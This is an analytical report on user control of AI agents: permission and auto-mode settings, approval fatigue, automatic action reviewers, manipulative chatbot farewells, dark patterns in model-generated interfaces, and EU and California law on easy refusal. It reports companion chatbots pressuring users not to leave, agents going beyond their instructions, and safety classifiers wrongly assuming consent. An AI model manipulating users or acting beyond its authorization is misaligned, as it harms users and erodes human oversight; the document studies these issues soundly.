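The table compares how users grant and withdraw lasting permissions. The entries come from the companies' own documentation, including Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, which covers agents in the code editor VS Code.

| Product | Granting a lasting permission | How long it lasts | Withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell commands | One answer in the prompt | All future sessions in the project | Type "/permissions", find the rule and remove it |
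| Codex in a terminal | Add the command to the allow list from the interface | Future runs | Edit a rules file and restart Codex |
| Claude in Chrome | One answer in the prompt | Until the user revokes it | Click the extension icon, the three dots and "Extension settings", then revoke the site |
| VS Code | One choice from a menu in the prompt | The session, the project or all future sessions, as chosen | Open "Configure Auto Approve" in the settings |

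The restart in the Codex row is an inference. OpenAI says Codex reads its rules files at startup, so a deleted rule presumably stays in force until Codex restarts.

In each product, users can grant the permission where they are already looking, but to withdraw it they have to know that a list of permissions exists and where to find it. This asymmetry may be a form of obstruction. Some of it is hard to avoid, because once a permission ends the prompts, users lose the obvious place to change their minds. A provider could reduce it by showing a small "allowed by your rule" label, with an undo button, whenever a saved permission lets an action through.

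The documentation doesn't show that any company deliberately made approvals hard to withdraw, and Anthropic has made withdrawing them easier. Users can now open Claude Code's permissions list while the agent is working, and any change applies from the agent's next action. In earlier versions, the "/permissions" command didn't run until the agent had finished its turn. OpenClaw may similarly have queued Yue's messages.

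Users can also misjudge how long a permission lasts. In VS Code, approval for "this session" sounds temporary, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that it can still apply when the user resumes the session, and that "closing the window doesn't withdraw it". Most people will see the approval menu without seeing the help page that contains this warning.

Claude Code also had a bug in its prompts about files. Users can attach a comment to their answer, for example to explain a refusal, but pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field used to approve the action for the rest of the session and discard the comment. Anthropic had little to gain from this, and has fixed and documented the bug.

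### Leaving auto mode

The asymmetry is larger for whole modes. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described Claude Code's existing prompts as "purposefully conservative." Less than five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October it said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans.

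A user in a terminal can leave auto mode for the current session by pressing Shift+Tab once. To start every session in Manual mode, the user must add a setting to a file, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. That setting's value for Manual is "default", although Manual is no longer the default on these plans. Users who had already chosen another starting mode keep it, but Claude Code asks them once whether to change it to auto. They can switch permanently to auto mode with one answer, but the documented way to switch back is to edit the file.

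The edit is a small obstacle for most programmers, who could make it in a minute. Requiring it still seems unnecessary, because the Claude in Chrome panel and the VS Code extension both remember a mode that the user picks from a menu. Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode doesn't work, which is sensible, because an agent that could change its own mode could also remove its own limits.

Users who switch from auto mode back to Manual to gain control may instead let some commands run with no review. Some users have saved rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as permission for every Python command. Auto mode suspends these rules so that the classifier can check the commands, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

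### How often people approve

According to Anthropic's August figure, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93 percent and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because a careful reviewer should approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them are safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which does not get tired, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives.

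Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after testers had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

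The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, while 2.4 percent of those in auto mode did. This comparison is less convincing because users choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

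People can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting. Claude Code still asked for approval by default when Anthropic collected the data for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions.

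Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an agent that doesn't wait for approval can also do more in each turn, which gives users more to interrupt. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 17 percent of them Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 32 percent the user wanted to add technical context or a correction. The figures show that experienced users remain involved, but they don't show that these users catch more dangerous actions.

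### Supervising a browser agent

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a person supervises an agent on manipulative websites. They built 16 sample sites resembling online shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked consent box. In the first phase, six agents attempted all 16 tasks and often fell for the dark patterns.

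In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They didn't know the study was about dark patterns. To avoid delays, the researchers showed them recordings of Operator at work. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement.

Participants avoided more dark patterns when they supervised the agent. The share who avoided pre-ticked boxes rose from 33 to 80 percent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by about nine percentage points.

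The improvement may also overstate the value of supervision. Participants often gave up on a task when the agent did something unexpected, which had no consequences with a video but could lose a real customer their booking. The study compared people working alone with people supervising Operator, so some of the gain may have come from the agent's own choices.

Supervising an agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 percent of cases when supervising, compared with 59 percent when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, often missing some of those actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

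The results also suggest that well-timed prompts have limits. In the first phase, Operator paused to ask for confirmation on five of the sites. These were the five that people found hardest alone, so Operator had paused in the right places. But they later had the lowest avoidance rates under human supervision, between 25 and 82 percent. People who couldn't see the trick by themselves often approved it when supervising too. The comparison is rough because the participants watched recordings instead of answering live prompts, but it suggests that a prompt should point to the ticked box or the hidden term, not just ask whether to continue.

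### Fewer prompts, but whose decision?

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that too many approval prompts make users less safe. They describe users who respond by turning off all restrictions, writing overly broad rules or approving commands they don't understand. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

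Automatic review removes most interruptions. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Each of the other 720 would interrupt the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approves 713 of them and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions and asks the user about the other three.

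People may pay more attention to the few questions that remain, especially if they cover more than a single command. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since a rejected plan may simply need another draft, but they do show that people don't approve everything an agent shows them.

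The main objection is that automatic review moves decisions from the user to the provider. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, including how to judge what a user has authorized. Users can change which systems the classifier trusts and which actions it blocks, but most will probably keep the defaults. OpenAI publishes the policy for its automatic reviewer, and Codex still has the user review actions by default.

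Anthropic's classifier has also struggled to determine what the user meant. In an early test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could take a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, when a yes or no from the user would have settled the question.

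Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. The company still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But on the affected plans, these users now start in auto mode unless they have set another default.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had called such questions an important kind of oversight. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted more of them, particularly when an agent had several reasonable options. Users lose very little when an agent runs a routine test command without asking, but they may want to choose which product it buys.

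Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopt auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, and longer runs can also increase usage. However, it announced the new default, published its reasons and kept Manual mode available. The settings file is at most commercial friction, and nothing in the documentation suggests deception.

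The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but isn't ready to rely on the classifier either. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) notes that the classifier let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and asks for more independent testing. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* similarly distinguishes approvals, which decide whether an action needs confirmation, from a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach even after approval. If the sandbox is well configured, a tired user can approve the wrong command and lose very little.

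## Obstruction that no designer chose

A product could drift towards dark patterns without anyone choosing them, because the company's tests favour designs that obstruct users, because its model has learned to discourage people from leaving, or because a coding model has copied manipulative designs from the web. Outsiders would then have no announced decision to dispute, unlike with Anthropic's change of default in Claude Code. The evidence for these mechanisms varies in strength, and little of it concerns agents.

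### What a retention test rewards

Companies often choose between two designs with an A/B test. They show each version to a random group of customers and keep the one that scores better on some measure. If that measure is retention, the share of customers who stay, a design can score better by making the product more useful or by making it harder to leave.

A hypothetical company sells a coding agent by monthly subscription. It shows 100,000 customers its existing cancellation page and another 100,000 a new page that lists their scheduled tasks above the cancel button. Over the month, 5,000 people in the first group cancel, compared with 4,600 in the second. Such a gap would almost never occur by chance in groups this large, so the company adopts the new page.

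The cancellation rate is the share of customers who want to leave multiplied by the share of those who manage it. Suppose everyone who wants to leave manages it on the old page. The new page's 4.6 percent could then come about in several ways:

- *Satisfied customers.* The list reminds 400 people of tasks they still need. Only 4.6 percent now want to leave, and all of them do.
- *Obstructed customers.* The same 5.0 percent want to leave, but 8 percent of them miss the button and give up.
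- *Annoyed and obstructed customers.* The cluttered page irritates people, so 5.5 percent want to leave, but about 16 percent of them fail.

The company has one measurement and two unknowns, so a larger test would not help. The company would need another measurement, such as whether the extra customers who stayed kept using the agent, or how many of them cancelled a month later.

Small gains also add up. Ten rounds of testing that each cut cancellations by 8 percent would lower the cancellation rate from 5.0 to about 2.2 percent. If obstruction explained the whole decline, more than half of the people who wanted to cancel would be unable to do so, even though no single change looked like a trick. Teams can make the same mistake with stop controls. A team that measures how many tasks its agent completes may see an improvement after moving the stop button into a menu because fewer users find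 it in time.

Amazon's internal documents describe this kind of selection in Prime sign-ups, but they cover only one company. An experiment on companion chatbots shows more directly what an engagement measure rewards. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,161 adults chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The bot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. Participants could then leave by pressing a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated whether they would consider quitting the app.

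| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit, out of 100 (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
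| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Participants stayed longer and sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies than after the polite one, so any of the five would have won an A/B test on engagement. The researchers traced the extra engagement mainly to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that enjoyment contributed. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about 75 percent of these, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

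Judging by the last column, a company that also tracked cancellations might drop the needy and coercive replies, because people said those would drive them away. But it would have little reason to drop the subtler manipulation of hinting at one more thing, which kept people longest and made them no keener to quit than a neutral reply did.

These participants were paid volunteers with no history with the app, and people's intentions after reading one exchange only weakly predict what they will do. But the main effect seems solid, since in another experiment with 1,160 people the hint worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

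### Chatbots that discourage goodbyes

The manipulative replies came from commercial products. De Freitas and colleagues had first audited six popular companion apps, sending 200 goodbyes to each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat, and the goodbye came from a prepared list, although the researchers call the 1,200 farewells "real" in their abstract. Two of them then judged whether each reply was manipulative.

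PolyBuzz replied manipulatively in 59 percent of cases, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.ai in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. Joshi and colleagues cite an average of 37 percent, which excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship with the user.

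These rates apply only when someone says goodbye, which most users don't do. Farewells appeared in 11 to 23 percent of conversations in the study's three sets of chat records, although the share passed half in some of the longest conversations.

The audit doesn't show why the apps behaved this way. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, sold no premium features at the time, which fits the idea that commercial incentives are responsible. The other five apps fit that explanation less well. Chai carries advertising but had the lowest rate of the five, less than half that of Replika, which has no advertising. Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters, so some of the clinginess there may come from the users who wrote them.

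Zinke-Wehlmann reviews research on how a model can become manipulative without anyone intending it, either because its training objectives favour manipulation, for instance by rewarding engagement, or because it imitates manipulative text in its training data. Training on users' ratings could have a similar effect, because people tend to rate flattery and claims of special understanding highly.

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may both exchange more of these messages and talk for longer. But a company that trained its model to prolong conversations could end up rewarding romantic messages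 whether or not they caused the extra length.

General-purpose assistants show a milder version. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT and Claude often praise a request, answer it and then offer to do something more. Its examples from companion apps are worse. One user complained that arguments with a chatbot quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". The paper doesn't measure how common these patterns are. Offers of more help are often welcome, but a coding agent that suggests another task after each one may also be running up the user's bill.

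### From DarkBench to newer models

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, the first benchmark of dark patterns in language models. They wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and gave them to 14 models. Three AI models judged the answers and found dark patterns in 48 percent of them on average. Rates ranged from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

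None of the six categories covers obstructing an exit. The "user retention" category, which had a rate of 77 percent, covers chatbots that foster a false sense of friendship. Because the prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, the rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Models from the same company tended to score alike, which suggests that a company's training choices affect the scores.

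Newer results suggest that models do not drift steadily towards manipulation. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. About a third are real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest are AI rewrites of real ones. The researchers chose messages that had led earlier models to break a set of design rules against flattery, posing as human and "engagement hooks" (tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for).

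Grok 3 broke the rules in 67.3 percent of checks, the highest rate of any model. Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest rate, at 13.8 percent. OpenAI's models also improved, with GPT-6 Astra at 19.2 percent. Three versions of Claude Opus from 2026 stayed near 30 percent, while the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed around 60 percent, with no clear improvement. The 969 messages became public in May and the newest models came out in September, so companies could have trained on them. However, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on a second set of longer conversations that the researchers kept private.

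The average rate of rule-breaking can fall while one behaviour gets worse. Claude Opus 5.5 broke slightly fewer rules overall than its predecessor, but its rate of failing to say it was an AI when users seemed to treat it as a person rose by 16 points. Engagement hooks are hard to measure. Rewording messages without altering their meaning changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other rule.

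Results from a broader benchmark are less encouraging. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran ten leading models through 48,540 simulated conversations and found that the models avoided the harmful behaviour being tested in only 53.1 percent of evaluations. That figure combines many subjects, from mental health to personal finance, and the simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so it is weak evidence of how often a model tries to keep someone talking.

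### Whether users notice

Drift would be easier to correct if users noticed it and complained, as Firefox users did before Mozilla built its AI switch. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral chatbot response. Participants readily spotted false authority, sexualised role play, commercial bias and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgment.

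Most participants resisted the manipulation they recognised, but a smaller group accepted or preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study is too small to estimate how common these reactions are. Participants saw the two responses together, which probably made the manipulation easier to spot than in everyday use.

Recognising manipulation doesn't always protect people from it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier research in which users identified a manipulative design and still reported that it had influenced them. Similarly, De Freitas and colleagues found that people rated the hint about one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but were no more inclined to quit the app. A company that waits for complaints or cancellations could therefore miss the tactic that works best.

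Participants in the study by Shi and colleagues also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user. People who blame themselves for staying too long are unlikely to report a fault in the product.

### Manipulative designs in generated code

A coding model can put a dark pattern into a product before the company tests anything. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a generated page can display correctly, pass every automated functional test and still manipulate users. Manipulative designs are common on the web pages that models learn from, so models may reproduce them as ordinary conventions.

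Krauß and colleagues reported early evidence of this in 2024. They had 20 people use ChatGPT to create pages for an online shop. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and ChatGPT gave no warning. Zinke-Wehlmann calls the prompts neutral, but Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, say the prompts called for designs that would increase purchases or newsletter sign-ups. Such prompts encourage designs that pressure customers, though they don't request deception.

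Chen and colleagues tested how much that reason matters. Four models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 1,080 shop components, such as search panels and cancellation forms. One third of the prompts stated no goal, one third listed business goals such as maximising sales and time on the site, and the rest listed principles of usable design. Designers labelled the dark patterns in each component, and the researchers counted only those that at least two designers identified.

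Even with no stated goal, 52.5 percent of the components the models generated contained a dark pattern. Ordinary business goals raised the share to 68.3 percent. The usability principles lowered it from 52.5 to 46.7 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer who asks a coding agent to build an account page that "reduces cancellations" is giving it a similar business goal.

Membership cancellation is the component closest to an off control, and 81.9 percent of the generated versions contained a dark pattern. The most extreme let customers pause their membership but not cancel it, while others warned of lost benefits. The high figure doesn't mean that most of these forms were hard to use, because the designers also counted colours chosen to steer people's emotions. The models mostly pressured users to stay and seldom blocked them from leaving. Across all 15 types of component,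 obstruction made up only 3.4 percent of the dark patterns the designers found.

The method may also have inflated the count. The designers relied partly on each model's written explanation of its design, and they saw each component without the page around it, which might have offered another way out.

In a second experiment on six types of component and two models, telling the model to behave better led to fewer components with dark patterns, but the differences between the prompts were not statistically significant. When the prompt stated no goal, 54.2 percent of components contained a dark pattern. The share was 48.6 percent with an instruction to avoid deceptive design and 38.9 percent with a list of human values, such as autonomy and informed consent.

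Generated designs could also spread widely. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) argues that AI developers may collect manipulative pages as training data, and that their models may then reproduce the designs in new pages, which other developers may collect in turn. The paper doesn't measure this loop. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that a tool's defaults can spread. When 73 graduate students used the website builder Lovable to make sites for 73 different businesses, they ended up with about a dozen recurring designs. The study wasn't about dark patterns, but if such a tool left the cancel button out of its usual account page, many unrelated companies could publish account pages without one.

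Generated code and retention testing could reinforce each other. A company can use a coding model to produce twenty versions of a cancellation page in an afternoon, then run an A/B test and keep the one that loses the fewest customers. Nobody involved has to think of a trick or recognise one. Both mechanisms have been tested and the combination is plausible, but none of these experiments tested them together or had a model write a stop button, an approval prompt or a setting that turns off an agent.

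### A hypothesis without a time series

None of these studies tracks the controls of a single agent product across versions. Huang and colleagues come closest by comparing successive models, but they measured replies to chat messages. A model's replies could become less clingy while the company moved the off control deeper into the settings, or the reverse could happen.

Drift in agent products is therefore a supported hypothesis, but it has not been measured. If it is correct, stopping or disabling an agent will take more steps over successive releases when the company gains from continued use, unless users object. A step count that stayed level or fell while the company kept testing for retention would be evidence against drift in that product. An increase alone would not confirm drift, because a deliberate redesign can also add steps. Distinguishing drift from deliberate redesign would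 require the company's test records.

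## Legal duties to make refusal and stopping easy

A regulator doesn't need a company's test records if the law judges a design by its result. Some laws in the European Union and California judge designs this way for particular choices, such as withdrawing consent to the use of personal data. Their drafters mostly had websites in mind, so these laws apply to an agent's off control only when the control also affects something they regulate.

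A hypothetical browser agent, sold by a large company to consumers in the EU and California, shows where these duties apply. A pop-up offers to let the agent "keep working in the background", and the user can accept with one click. The agent then reads the pages in open tabs, watches prices and repeats saved tasks after the user has closed the window. To stop this, the user must open the menu, choose "Settings", "Advanced" and "Agent", clear a box and confirm the choice. Turning the activity off therefore takes six steps, compared with one to turn it on. The switch works and is labelled accurately, so the only fault is obstruction.

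### Withdrawing consent under the GDPR

The most direct European rule is Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law: "It shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent." The rule binds any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. In their 2020 guidelines on consent, the EU's data-protection authorities explained that someone who consents with one click must in practice be able to withdraw just as easily.

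The six-step switch fails this test if the background activity depends on consent. A French case suggests regulators would take the extra steps seriously. In January 2022 the French data-protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The authority applied France's cookie law, which uses the GDPR's standard of consent.

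The provider could avoid Article 7(3) by relying on a different legal basis. The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent when it needs the data to perform a contract, or when it has a "legitimate interest" that the user's own interests do not outweigh. The provider might argue that reading tabs is the service the customer ordered. That argument is good for a tab in which the user has asked the agent to work, but poor for pages the agent reads without being asked. If a regulator accepted the argument, the user might still have a right to object, but the GDPR does not require objecting to be as easy as accepting.

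The rule doesn't cover some agents because their makers never handle the data. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, so its developers don't normally receive the email it reads, although the company whose model it calls may receive it.

### Platforms, unfair practices and high-risk AI

The EU's Digital Services Act explicitly bans dark patterns on online platforms. Under Article 25, platforms may not design or operate an interface that "deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service" or otherwise impairs their ability to decide freely. An online platform is a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. Most small companies are exempt. The browser agent works privately for one person, so Article 25 does not apply to it.

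An assistant built into a social network could fall under Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the article excludes any practice that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. SVRV's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a brief from a German expert council on consumer policy, cites Article 25 as an example of a rule that regulators cannot enforce effectively because its scope is unclear.

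The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to nearly all companies that sell to consumers. When authorities judge whether a practice is aggressive, they must consider any "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to a customer's use of their rights under the contract, such as ending it or switching to another product. If an agent's terms promise that users can turn off background activity at any time, requiring six steps to do so might be such a barrier. The directive doesn't set a maximum number of steps, though, and a regulator would also have to show that the barrier was likely to change an average consumer's decisions.

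Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to any company that sells or uses an AI system, whatever the system's purpose. It bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An awkward settings menu falls far short of that threshold. A violation would be more plausible if an agent gave its user deliberately false warnings about switching it off and this caused a serious financial loss.

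Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop control only for high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing, and safety components of products such as machinery. Providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

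A consumer browser agent is not high-risk by default under the EU AI Act. If an employer used it to rank job applicants, the employer could take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the system's purpose. Even then, Article 14 protects the staff who oversee the system, and it doesn't limit how many steps it takes to stop the system or how long the system takes to stop.

### California counts the steps

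California's privacy regulations require "symmetry in choice", which means that the path to a more privacy-protective option "shall not be longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the path to a less protective one. The rule applies to businesses whose revenue or data use exceeds certain thresholds. It covers how they obtain consent and how Californians make requests under the state's privacy law, such as telling a company to stop selling their data or sharing it for targeted advertising.

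Under the regulations, the steps in a request to stop sales or sharing are counted from the click on the "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link to the completed request, and the steps for opting back in are counted from the customer's first sign of interest to completion. Finding the opt-out link therefore doesn't count, although the law separately requires a clear and conspicuous link on the company's homepage.

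In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency applied the rule to the American arm of Honda. By default, Honda's website allowed advertising cookies, small files that let other companies track visitors. To opt out, a visitor had to turn off a switch and then click "Confirm My Choices". Opting back in took a single click on "Allow All". The agency treated the extra step for opting out as a violation.

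Honda agreed to pay $632,500, mostly for conduct unrelated to cookies. The agency attributed $382,500 to Honda's mishandling of privacy requests from 153 people, for instance by demanding more information than it needed. It did not specify an amount for the cookie tool. Honda also agreed to have a user-experience designer evaluate how it takes privacy requests. Because the case settled, no court has tested whether one additional click is enough to break the law.

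Turning the browser agent off takes six times as many steps as turning it on, but the symmetry rule applies only if the switch controls a choice that the privacy law protects. If the provider shares browsing data with advertisers while the agent works in the background, and the switch is how users refuse that sharing, the design breaks the rule. If the provider uses the data only to run its own agent, Californians generally have no right to opt out of that use, so the extra steps are probably lawful.

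California's regulations also treat a company's intent as only one factor in deciding whether an interface is a dark pattern. An interface can still qualify if the company never meant to impair anyone's choice but knows that it does and hasn't fixed it. A regulator could therefore act against a company that knew its off switch was defective and left it that way, without proving that anyone planned the defect.

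### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would close some of these gaps. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and add rules on dark patterns and addictive design. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so they are unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

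Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that any company targeting EU consumers would have to comply, wherever it is based, and one article of the proposal deals specifically with agents that make purchases. Early news coverage left it unclear whether the proposal covers AI assistants. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists social media, online shops, streaming services and games among the services affected, but does not mention assistants.

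Article 10 would prohibit companies from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. An annex would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists "deliberately complicated refusal mechanisms" among them.

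The six-step switch could well fall under that ban. The provider could reply that turning a feature off later differs from refusing it, and that nobody complicated the menu deliberately. A regulator could then rely on the general prohibition, which depends on a design's likely effect. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". That would make it harder for the provider to argue that leaving a free background feature on is not a commercial choice.

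In February, the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) proposed a stricter rule that would treat an interface as deceptive by design whenever refusal, withdrawal or exit is harder than acceptance, even if the friction builds up over several steps. Under that rule, the step count alone would have been enough to classify the agent's interface as deceptive.

The right to turn off addictive features, which the November news reports emphasised, is in Article 17. Services would have to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could foreseeably do so. EDRi policy adviser Domínguez de Olazábal writes that these include autoplay, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. The right might cover a companion chatbot's hints that it has one more thing to say whenever its user tries to leave. It probably would not cover the browser agent's background activity, because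 that goes on while the user is doing something else.

The Commission considered turning such features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer's experience. In its consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that, as with cookie banners, companies will comply through tedious controls and then blame the law for the annoyance. That could easily happen, but Firefox's two-click AI switch shows that companies can make the controls simple.

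### Agents that buy things

The proposal addresses agents in Article 26, which applies to software that can enter into contracts for a consumer without human intervention. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry in Legal 500, explains that on first use the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, based on criteria such as a maximum price, or none. The consumer could change this choice at any time. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that the provider would have to offer easily accessible and understandable tools for setting the agent's parameters.

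If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user has chosen full autonomy. An agent whose provider earns commissions from shops would therefore interrupt its user more often than one funded by subscriptions. This would partly reverse the usual incentive, because a provider that wanted fewer approval prompts would have a reason to give up commissions.

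If the browser agent reorders groceries in the background and the user can restore confirmations only through the six-step menu, that design would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for "easily accessible" tools. Sibony and colleagues note that Article 29 would also prohibit interface designs that undermine compliance with the new digital rules. But if the agent only reads tabs, answers email or edits files, it makes no contracts, so Article 26 doesn't apply. Article 26 also excludes financial services.

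Article 26 lets the user decide in advance what the agent may buy, which is different from being able to interrupt it. Being able to interrupt an agent matters more if the law holds users responsible for what it does. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. According to Legal 500, the court held, on the evidence so far, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer-fraud law.

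The table shows how each rule applies to the six-step switch and to a stop button that does nothing when the user presses it during a task.

| Rule | Applies from | Six steps to turn off background activity | A stop button that fails during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 7(3) | May 25, 2018 | Breach if the activity relies on consent | No breach unless the button is also how users withdraw consent |
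| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | February 17, 2024 | Does not apply, since the agent is not an online platform | Does not apply |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | February 2, 2025 | No breach, too little harm | Breach only with manipulation and significant harm |
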